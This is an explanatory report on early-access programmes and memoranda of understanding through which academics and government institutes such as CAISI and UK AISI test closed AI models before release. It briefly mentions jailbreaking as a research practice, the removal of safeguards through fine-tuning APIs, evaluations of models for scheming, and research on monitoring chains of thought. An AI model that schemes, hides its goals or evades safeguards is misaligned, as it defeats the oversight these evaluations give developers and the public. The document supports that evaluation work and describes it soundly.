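# Early access for vetted academics and governments as a route to external evaluation of AI models

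## What are early-access programmes and memoranda of understanding?

An early-access programme lets outsiders test a company's AI model before its public release. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together, and companies can use one to arrange such access. On 29 August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its new AI Safety Institute had signed MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI (*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, and it planned to suggest ways to make them safer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that later withheld a model would not breach a contract.

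Anthropic was already sharing some of its models with the US institute's British counterpart, according to Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds*. The British institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, and the US one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

Academics get access to unreleased models another way, by applying to the developer or being invited, and the developer decides whom to approve. An approved researcher is called a vetted academic, and early access is permission to use a model before its public release. Both academics and government institutes carry out external evaluation, in which people outside the developer test what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. External evaluation done before the public release is called pre-deployment testing.

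### Why outsiders need permission

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and test it without asking permission. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave this as the reason Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download, were popular with safety researchers. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers. Their customers have only API access, which means that their software sends inputs to the model and receives its outputs through an application programming interface (API). The developer can see what each customer sends, limit how much they send and close their account.

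This control matters because safety researchers often want outputs that the developer prohibits. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, includes jailbreaking, which means wording an input so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. A model's safeguards consist of this refusal training and the filters (classifiers) and monitors that developers place around the model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to jailbreak Claude "without prior authorization from Anthropic", although the company lets people who work in cybersecurity or the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals, forbid users to bypass the company's safety mitigations. A separate agreement governs the API. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* add that users who circumvent its safeguards may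 lose access.

It is harder to know how often companies enforce such rules against researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they wrote that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Midjourney, for example, repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". They withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers. Their wider account of the field came from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research, so it leaves out anyone the rules had deterred.

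Researchers also face some legal risk, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue over unauthorised access to its computers. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) wrote that a researcher who provokes forbidden outputs through an authorised account arguably breaks only the company's terms, since the Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, but they called the legal position unclear. Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing promise to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope ambiguous.

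A tester with permission may also get things that ordinary customers do not. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics. A developer can lift the query limits for a tester it trusts, and can either switch off the filters or supply a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. It can also agree to zero data retention, meaning that it stores none of the tester's inputs and outputs, which matters when the tester's questions are secret.

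Evaluators sort access by how much of the model's interior a tester can see:

- With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. A tester with a helpful-only model still has black-box access if that is all they can do with it.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues also put basic fine-tuning here, meaning further training of the model on data that the tester supplies.
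- White-box access opens all the internals, and the tester can fine-tune the model by methods of their own design.

### The life of a model

A model exists for some time before its launch. During training, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints, at intervals. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Staff may then start using it for their own work, including research on the next model. This internal deployment often begins before the public has heard of the model. The developer eventually chooses a launch candidate, the version it means to release, and adds the product's safeguards. It usually publishes a system card, its own report on the model's testing and safeguards, at or near release. Updates follow, and the model behind a product's name can change without much notice.

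An outside test can fall at any of these points. Testing a checkpoint gives the earliest warning, but the model is still unfinished. Testing during internal deployment would cover the period when the developer's own staff and systems depend on the model and nobody else can examine it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of this stage appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) states that developers were increasingly using highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that when a public product goes wrong, people notice and the company often responds, whereas outsiders cannot see problems with internal use. The phrase "pre-deployment testing" can mislead, because the model may already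 be in use inside the company when the test begins.

Evaluators with early access typically test a launch candidate in the days or weeks before release. At this stage, their findings can still lead the developer to delay the launch or change the safeguards. But the developer may keep changing the model before release, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that the version evaluators tested may differ too much from the one the public gets. After release, anyone with an account can test the model, but by then any harm it can do is also possible.

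### Four routes to an outside test

Outsiders test closed models by four main routes.

| Route | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | What governs the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vetted academics | The developer, from applications or by invitation | The researcher's funders, sometimes with free or cheaper API use from the developer | Programme terms or a research agreement, often with a duty of confidentiality |
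| Government institutes | The government sets up the institute; the developer agrees to work with it | Taxpayers | An MoU or another voluntary agreement |
| Contracted evaluators | The developer | Often not public | A private contract |
| Users of the released product | The users themselves | The users, at the public price | Terms of service and usage policy |

Harrington and Vermeulen looked at six developers in 2024 and found evidence that three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, used outside experts in pre-release testing. The companies mostly invited experts in fields that matched their own concerns, especially biosecurity, and expected strict confidentiality. Four of the six also ran programmes that subsidised API use for researchers. These programmes differ from early access because subsidised use of a released model does not let researchers see the next one any earlier. Longpre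 and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helped an applicant, and that people without connections might never hear back.

A government institute picks its own staff and does not need any one company's approval to exist or to pay salaries, but it relies on the company for access to the model. The routes also overlap, since the British institute brought in private testing organisations to help.

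Those organisations belong to the third route when a developer engages them directly. Apollo Research and Irregular are examples of contracted evaluators. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant deeper access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence timing, scope and the publication of results. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer paid its evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want a rule requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

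The last route accounts for most outside assessment, according to the same source. Longpre and colleagues list discoveries that researchers made on released systems, including jailbreaks in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's own API. Developers can also lift their restrictions temporarily. Harrington and Vermeulen recount that Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied special APIs for a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, which did not ban people for inappropriate inputs.

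Writers disagree on what counts as "third-party" testing. Harrington and Vermeulen call a test "second-party" when the developer authorises and assists it, and "third-party" only when the researchers are fully independent. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for auditors who work inside the company under contract. A developer's claim of third-party testing can therefore mean testing by an independent researcher with an ordinary account or by a firm that the developer selected.

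### Origins, 2019 to 2024

Partnerships of this kind go back at least to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, announced in February 2019. The company first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the weights described above), because it feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. In August, OpenAI also said that four research groups were studying the still unreleased full-size model. Cornell University looked at how readily people believe generated disinformation, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's text.

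The terms resemble later ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI signed a non-commercial legal agreement with each partner and provided the model, a secure interface for drawing samples from it, or both. Each arrangement took "extensive negotiation", and OpenAI published a generic version of the agreement for others to use.

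OpenAI used the partners' results in deciding whether to release the full-size model, which it did in November. In Cornell's survey, people gave text from that model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to release the model. The Middlebury group had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse and went ahead. The stakes were lower because others had already built their own copies of GPT-2. OpenAI had spoken with more than five such groups by August.

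The company chose its partners and decided whether to release the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board instead decide who received early access during a staged release. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering result.

Governments took up external testing in 2023, at first by asking companies for voluntary commitments. Harrington and Vermeulen summarise those that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the White House that July. The companies promised to have their models tested before release, partly by outside experts, for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and to make it easier for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities. In November, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, committed to building their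 own capacity for safety testing. That autumn, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta also voluntarily agreed to let the new British institute test their advanced models before deployment. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include external evaluations, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note.

Voluntary promises did not always get the British institute access to models before their release. Harrington and Vermeulen, citing press accounts, report that by the spring of 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each released new models without giving it access first. Google and Anthropic let it run some tests on Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their full release. Developers reportedly worried that giving Britain access would set a precedent for other countries. They also complained that the institute had told them too little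 about how it would run the tests, how long they would take and what would happen to the results.

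## How do academics get access to a model before release?

OpenAI has both invited academics to test its unreleased models and published open calls for applications. Harrington and Vermeulen reported how OpenAI chose its testers for GPT-4, but they marked the selection process at Anthropic and Inflection as "unclear". OpenAI is therefore the best example to examine, though other developers may work differently.

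### From invitations to an open call

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave 50 outside researchers early versions of the model to attack and evaluate. It chose people with research or work experience in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, law and education. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and OpenAI acknowledged a bias towards academics in the United States, Canada and Britain.

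OpenAI then set up a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of paid outside experts, and published a call for applications. Members test models at various stages of development and occasionally get a base model, which lacks some of the later safety training. OpenAI said it wanted members from a range of countries and fields, but Harrington and Vermeulen found no public information about whom it had accepted.

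The groups of testers grew. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them, according to its *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). They had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months before release. These figures do not show how many of the testers were academics.

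Anthropic and Inflection chose specialists to test their models. Anthropic gave unreleased models to Gryphon Scientific for biosecurity testing. It also worked with the child-safety organisation Thorn and with a Singaporean public agency that tested its models in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay. Inflection used biosecurity experts and mental health professionals. Developers choose such testers to suit their own concerns, so academics with their own research questions need a different arrangement. OpenAI offered one at the end of 2024.

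### OpenAI's programme of December 2024

In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invited safety and security researchers, academic or not, to apply for access to its "next frontier models". The only model it named in the accompanying terms was o3-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI dated the terms 20 December 2024 and closed applications on 10 January 2025, so applicants had about three weeks, including the Christmas holidays, to propose research on a model they had probably never used.

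OpenAI suggested two kinds of work. Researchers could build evaluations of capabilities with serious safety or security implications, and OpenAI encouraged them to explain the threat that made each capability worth measuring. They could also build controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model might cause significant harm without further safeguards. OpenAI wanted the demonstrations to use scenarios that widely used models could not already carry out. That makes sense for finding new dangers, but applicants had to guess what the new model could do before they had tried it.

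OpenAI gave three examples of suitable research. One compared AI agents with human experts at AI research and development, another tested models for scheming (pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge), and the third, AgentHarm, measured how harmful AI agents could be. The first two resemble work that outside organisations had already done for OpenAI. Its Hiroshima report mentions that Apollo Research tested the earlier model o1 for scheming and that METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested it on AI research tasks. The call was open to new people, but its examples pointed them towards risks that OpenAI was already studying.

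OpenAI also wrote that the programme did not replace its formal safety testing or red teaming. The announcement does not describe any way for an academic's finding to delay a release, and it does not name any successful applicants or resulting papers. In July 2026, it still listed 10 January 2025 as the closing date for applications.

### What the terms mean for a study

OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) add four clauses to the Business Terms that generally govern use of its API. Each clause affects how a researcher can design a study or how others can check it.

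Participants could use the model only for safety research, which OpenAI did not define. A test of whether the model helps a novice make a weapon clearly qualifies, but a study of how it affects students' writing might not. A researcher planning such a study would have had to ask OpenAI whether it qualified or wait for the public release.

The same clause prohibited participants from sharing their access with anyone. Read literally, it meant that an approved professor could not hand the experiments to an unapproved doctoral student. It also made replication harder, because a second group that doubted a result could not use the first group's access to repeat the experiment. The second group would need its own approval or have to wait until the model was public. By then OpenAI might have changed the model, so a different result would not show that the first group had made a mistake.

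OpenAI could review the researchers' prompts and the model's completions to enforce the terms, so its staff could see a team's unpublished test questions and its results as they came in. That would do no harm in many studies. It matters more for a benchmark, because a developer could train a later model on the questions, and a high score would then mean little. It also matters when the prompts contain personal information or hazardous technical detail. The four clauses include no promise of zero data retention, so a team that needed one would have had to negotiate it separately.

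The access was a "beta service", which OpenAI could change, interrupt or cancel. It could also withdraw any feature without notice. Suppose a team plans to ask the model 1,000 questions ten times each, to see how much its answers vary. If OpenAI updates the model after the fourth round, the team cannot safely combine the remaining answers with the earlier ones, because they come from a different system. If OpenAI ends the access at that point, the team has only four rounds of answers. A careful team would run its most important measurements first and record the date and model version of every answer. It would also have to accept that OpenAI could stop the study at any time, including after an unwelcome result.

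A further clause barred participants from distilling OpenAI's models (training another model to imitate them), trying to extract the company's technology, using outputs to train a model, or infringing anyone's intellectual property or privacy rights. These rules protect OpenAI from competitors, but they also rule out some ordinary research methods. Researchers with thousands of answers to grade sometimes train a small model to grade them, which would break the rules if they trained it on outputs from the early-access model. Security researchers study whether outsiders can reconstruct parts of a closed model from its outputs, and Harrington and Vermeulen cite work that identified a model's top layer this way. Participants could not attempt the same attack on the unreleased model, although it would be useful to know before the launch whether it worked.

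Finally, participants did not have to give OpenAI any feedback, so a researcher could keep a new testing method private until publication. OpenAI could use any feedback it did receive without restriction. The clauses do not cover publication, so any limit on it would have to come from OpenAI's other terms or a separate agreement.

### What researchers say they need

OpenAI offered access through its API, which suits some kinds of research much better than others. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) analysed 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers to study what safety researchers need.

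To select the papers, they started with safety research published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, then added relevant papers that cited it. For each paper, they recorded where the researchers worked, how those researchers accessed the models and what they did with them. Of the 37 industry papers, 26 used only models built by the researchers or their employer, compared with one of the 18 academic papers. Ten of the academic papers used open models, five used an API and two used a mixture.

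This sample leans towards industry because the search started with companies' own publications. Published papers also don't show which projects researchers gave up for lack of access, but the interviews provide some evidence of this. Six of the interviewees worked at academic institutions, four worked at AI companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies. Seven of them, all mainly academics, said access was a major factor in which projects they pursued. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but said the project was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune. Twelve interviews are too few to estimate how often researchers give up projects for this reason.

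The needs differed by field:

- Evaluation research mostly requires sending a model many inputs and reading the outputs. Five of the 15 evaluation papers used only an API. Interviewees thought that plenty of useful work remained possible this way, but one said that it was expensive to run enough queries for statistically significant results.
- Alignment research tries to make models behave as their users want. Almost three-quarters of these papers involved fine-tuning, and none of the 19 relied on an API alone.
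- Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works inside. It requires researchers to inspect and alter the model's internals, and none of these 25 papers relied on an API alone either.
- Robustness research, on how models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs, often used fine-tuning and the probabilities behind a model's outputs. This group had only seven papers, so its results are weaker.

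An early-access programme that offers a standard API is most useful for evaluations, which are what OpenAI asked for in December 2024. It is much less useful for studying why a model behaves as it does.

Early access to the best models is still useful because open models cannot always replace them. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. One interviewee studied how models handle variables, for example when a user tells the model to let x stand for a certain word. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, and there was little point in studying how a model does something it does badly.

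Eight interviewees also complained that developers told them too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager give the example of a writer who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's preferences between outputs. The writer later learned from several credible sources that the model had not been trained this way, so the explanation was wrong.

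Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build a research API. It would give trusted researchers information about a model's size and training, show the probabilities behind its outputs, and let them fine-tune it. It would also offer families of related models, so that researchers could see how size or training affects a model. Older versions would stay available so that others could repeat an experiment, whereas under OpenAI's early-access terms they would not.

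### Credits for released models

For researchers who use the public API, the main obstacle is often money. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave them API credits, but only for released models. The table shows the two programmes' terms in August 2024, as Harrington and Vermeulen recorded them, along with two other schemes. The terms may have changed since.

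| Scheme | What researchers got | Eligible research | How to apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | API credits, for researchers with limited money and institutional support | Topics including alignment, fairness, interpretability, misuse and social impact | Describe the project and yourself; a decision took four to six weeks, and unsuccessful applicants got no reply |
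| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | $1,000 in API credits for its standard models, without fine-tuning | Safety and alignment | Send a research plan and a profile; Anthropic reviewed applications on the first Monday of each month |
| Cohere's research grants | Grants and access to models | Safety, capabilities, multilingual work and beneficial uses, with a peer-reviewed result as the goal | Describe the project, its goals, the models and yourself; Cohere gave no review time |
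| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Credits and computing power that companies had donated | Depended on the donor | US-based researchers applied to the National Science Foundation |

Harrington and Vermeulen also mention a programme at Inflection in their main text, but their table lists none there, so only three companies may have had such programmes, rather than four.

Anthropic gave researchers in its programme free credits but no exemption from its usage policy, so they had no more right to jailbreak Claude than paying customers had. A safety researcher could risk losing their account by running an experiment that Anthropic's credits had paid for.

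In the NAIRR pilot, researchers applied to a public body, the National Science Foundation, but each donor could still decide what they might study with its gift. OpenAI donated up to $1.25 million in credits, including $1 million for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits and access to models such as GPT-4. Anthropic supported ten researchers working on climate change, but excluded evaluations of Claude and other research on the model.

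Harrington and Vermeulen warn that a company might supply a slightly different model through a research API than through its public products. They advise researchers assessing a released model's safety to use the public version.

### How developers choose, and whom they leave out

Developers publish little about how they select researchers. The credit programmes asked applicants for a profile and a description of their project, which give a developer most of what it needs. It can confirm the applicant's identity and affiliation and review what they have published or worked on. OpenAI relied mainly on this record when it chose the GPT-4 group. The developer can also use the proposal to judge whether the research fits the programme and which model and features it requires.

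The last consideration is security, which matters most when the access is sensitive. Bucknall and Trager suggest that developers give each project only the access it needs. More sensitive access would go to more trusted researchers, who might have to sign a confidentiality agreement and show that they have the procedures and equipment to keep information safe. OpenAI's public call and early-access terms set no such standard, perhaps because participants would never receive a copy of the model.

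Developers have good reasons to be selective. To a developer, a safety researcher who tries to make a model produce instructions for a weapon looks just like someone who wants the instructions. Developers also worry that testers will leak what an unreleased model can do. Bucknall and Trager add that a rival can cheaply copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the outputs, which helps explain why OpenAI bans this practice. Even a model's size can be sensitive, because it may give competitors a target to match.

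But the same process lets a company favour research that suits it. Applicants have to reveal their plans, and Harrington and Vermeulen argue that developers can use this information to give low priority to work that falls outside their interests or threatens their business. A company has an obvious reason to turn away its critics. Harrington and Vermeulen describe what developers could do, but they do not document any refusals. Such evidence would be hard to collect. OpenAI did not reply to the people it rejected from its credit programme, so they could not tell whether the company disliked their proposal, distrusted them or had too few staff to read it. Longpre and colleagues found that developers devoted few resources to selection, which may have contributed to backlogs.

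Independent researchers have no institution to vouch for them, and rules that require an affiliation can exclude even people who have one. EU copyright law, for example, defines research organisations as bodies that mainly do research or teaching, either without profit or for a recognised public purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that this kind of definition may miss researchers at organisations that also campaign, and that people who study AI's effects on society are more likely to work there.

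Access also depends on where researchers live. The GPT-4 testers came mostly from a few rich countries, and the NAIRR pilot accepted only researchers based in the United States. Researchers elsewhere may find it harder to pay for API use themselves, so losing a place in a credit programme could end their project. OpenAI's GPT-4o group shows that a developer can recruit more widely, but that group did red teaming for the company, so its make-up does not show who would get access for their own research.

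Bucknall and Trager concede that under their system of trust, it would be hard to decide who belongs in each tier and what counts as research. They suggest that a board independent of the company's research staff could make these decisions. Harrington and Vermeulen want a body outside the company to choose the researchers, including those who test models before release.

### How OpenAI describes its outside partners

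OpenAI has also described its work with academics and governments in a report to the OECD under the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The framework, launched in February 2025, gives organisations a standard form for reporting how they follow a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Participation is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the responses in full. The first round produced 25 reports.

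In its response of April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it partners with "third party independent labs, academics, experts, and more" to check its findings on key risks. So academics take part in the company's testing, but OpenAI did not say there how it vets them or whether they see a model before its release. It was more specific about governments. Besides its agreement with the US institute, it reported a voluntary agreement with the British one, also from August 2024.

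## What do memoranda between developers and governments say?

OpenAI's agreements with the American and British institutes both date from August 2024, and neither text appears to be public. None of the US institute's later agreements with developers appears to be public either. Outsiders know about them from press releases, a set of slides and comments by spokespeople. Britain and Australia have published several other memoranda in full, but these mostly concern public services, science and investment.

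### The US agreements

The memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 covered research as well as access to models. According to NIST, the institute and the two companies would study how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute would work closely with its British counterpart in suggesting improvements. NIST said the work built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the voluntary commitments that companies had made to his administration.

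Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that President Trump overrode Biden's order after taking office. The memoranda survived, and on 5 May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that the government had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, which now reflected the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, a set of more than 90 policy recommendations that the White House published in July 2025. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

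NIST did not explain what had changed in the renegotiation, but its two announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024, NIST wrote mainly about safety research and ways to reduce risk. In 2026, it wrote about national security, "voluntary product improvements" and the government's understanding of international competition in AI, and it did not mention the British institute. These differences may reflect the politics of each administration more than the terms of the agreements.

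Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that Google declined to comment and xAI did not immediately respond. It linked the agreements to officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's recently unveiled Mythos model.

The number of agreements is slightly uncertain. In slides from March 2026, before the new agreements, NIST (2026) listed its memoranda as "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". (GSA is the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.) This could mean that three developers had already signed, although NIST had announced only two, or that CAISI had three memoranda in total, including those with the British institute and the GSA.

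### What NIST says they provide

The slides are the most detailed official description of the US memoranda. They list three benefits for CAISI:

- "Privileged access" to models before and after deployment.
- Confidential sharing of evaluation results, so that developers can improve their safeguards and evaluators can improve their methods.
- A waiver of the developer's terms of service, so that CAISI can jailbreak a model and look for security problems.

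Independent researchers who test a released model usually have no such waiver.

In May 2026, NIST said that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, but it did not say that the agreements require this. NIST also said that the agreements support testing in classified environments, where an evaluator could ask questions based on secret information about weapons or cyberattacks without exposing that information on an ordinary network. It did not explain whether developers install their models on government computers for this testing or provide access some other way.

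By then, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That count includes evaluations done before and after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI tested in time to affect a launch. It also does not show how many models developers released without offering them to CAISI first.

Several basic terms remain unknown. NIST said in 2024 that it would receive "major new models", but it has not published a definition of "major". It has not disclosed how many days before release a developer should provide a model, whether the developer must supply the version it intends to launch, or how either side can end the agreement. The full texts might specify these terms or be just as vague.

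Anyone can request the memoranda under the US Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and confidential commercial information. No copy obtained this way seems to have been published, though someone may hold one privately.

Some US memoranda on AI are public, including one between the Department of Energy and the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department (Department of Energy, 2024). The two departments "intend to collaborate" through visits, information exchanges and planning for possible joint research. Staff from Energy's national laboratories can take part and discuss information with NIST as needed. "Intend to" is typical wording for a memorandum because it records the parties' plans without obliging them to carry them out. This memorandum is between two parts of one government, so it gives little idea of what a company would accept.

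### Evaluators from other agencies

NIST is a measurement and standards agency and lacks some of the expertise needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to bring in specialists from elsewhere in the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health.

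The institute chairs the taskforce, and the other members contribute specialists, equipment and money or other resources. Together they develop tests, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

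A developer that signs an agreement with CAISI may therefore have its model tested by people from military and intelligence agencies. NIST wrote that evaluators from across the government may take part in evaluations and that they regularly give feedback through TRAINS. According to the March slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". If CAISI finds that a model is good at breaking into a certain kind of system, these agencies could use the finding to protect such systems, but NIST does not say whether they could also use it to attack systems belonging to others.

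Developers may care which agencies can work with the models they give to CAISI. Insurance Journal reported that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of its AI. The Pentagon was a member of TRAINS at the time. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic could prevent a particular agency from working with a model it had given to CAISI.

### The British memoranda

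Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, has published its memoranda with three developers. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) dates from February, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) from July, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) from December. None of them contains the word "testing" or promises the government access to a model before its release.

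The Anthropic memorandum has one sentence about UK AISI, in which the parties agree to continue their research on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. In the rest, the government and Anthropic plan to explore AI tools that would help people find public information and services online. They also want to work on scientific research, the supply chain for AI, support for start-ups and universities, and the use of Anthropic's data on how people use its models. One result was an AI assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. Anthropic announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build the assistant, starting with help for people looking for work.

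The OpenAI memorandum has four sections. The first is an introduction on the potential of AI, the second covers the use of AI in government and business, and the third covers infrastructure, including OpenAI's possible participation in the government's AI Growth Zones. In the fourth, on exchanging technical information, OpenAI and the government agree to work together to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" a new programme for sharing information with UK AISI, joint safety research and the development of safeguards, so OpenAI could do none of these things and still act consistently with the text.

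Google DeepMind made the clearest commitment on access. In its memorandum, the company agrees to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". It also agrees to exchange information on AI capabilities, including signs that progress is speeding up, effects on the economy and new security risks. The parties did not define "priority", which could mean access before the public, before other testers, or with more technical support. The memorandum also gives British scientists "priority access" to Google DeepMind's tools for scientific research, so the phrase does not necessarily refer to unreleased models.

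The other two main sections deal with public services and science. For example, Google DeepMind would try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and help launch automated laboratories. The company also promised to support the goals of a technology deal between Britain and the United States. In its press release on the memorandum, DSIT (2025) credited that deal with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November 2025 alone. The memorandum itself includes no financial commitments.

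The table compares the main terms of the three British memoranda and a similar Australian one.

| Term | UK and Anthropic | UK and OpenAI | UK and Google DeepMind | Australia and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main purposes | Public services, science, supply chains, start-ups | Use of AI in government and business, infrastructure, information exchange | Public services, science, AI security | Safety, productivity, infrastructure, skills |
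| Access to models for testing | No clause | No clause | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI, without a date or definition | No clause |
| Information sharing | Research with UK AISI; data on AI use | A possible programme with UK AISI | Technical exchange with UK AISI on capabilities, economic effects and risks | Technical exchanges with safety institutes; data on AI use |
| Confidentiality | No clause | No clause | Compliance with data privacy law; a separate agreement for personal data | No clause |
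| Legal status | Voluntary and not legally binding | Voluntary and not legally binding | Voluntary and not legally binding | A statement of intent without legal effect |
| Length and termination | No clause | No clause | 36 months, with no clause on ending it early | No clause |

None of the published memoranda has confidentiality rules that would protect a model or its test results, though a company would normally want strict ones before giving a government its unreleased model. The British institute's testing therefore probably depends on other, unpublished agreements. The memorandum with OpenAI also suggests this by referring to an "existing partnership" with UK AISI, as does the one with Anthropic, which describes research that was already under way. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute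 on testing its most capable models since November 2023, two years before it signed the published memorandum.

Google DeepMind also signed a separate research memorandum with the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025. Its text does not seem to be public, and the two sides described it slightly differently. Isaac and Larter wrote that Google DeepMind would share its "proprietary models, data and ideas". The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists data and ideas but not models. Both sides planned joint publications, research on AI's economic effects, and research on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Only Google DeepMind mentioned research on whether models act against users' emotional and social interests. The institute may simply have written a shorter summary, but without the memorandum's text, outsiders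 cannot tell whether the agreement gives the institute access to any model it did not already have.

### Microsoft and Australia

Microsoft announced an agreement with UK AISI in May 2026, alongside its agreement with CAISI. Again, only announcements seem to be available. According to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the UK agreement covers methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, as well as research into how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations. Microsoft planned to work with CAISI to develop shared datasets and procedures for probing unexpected behaviour and misuse.

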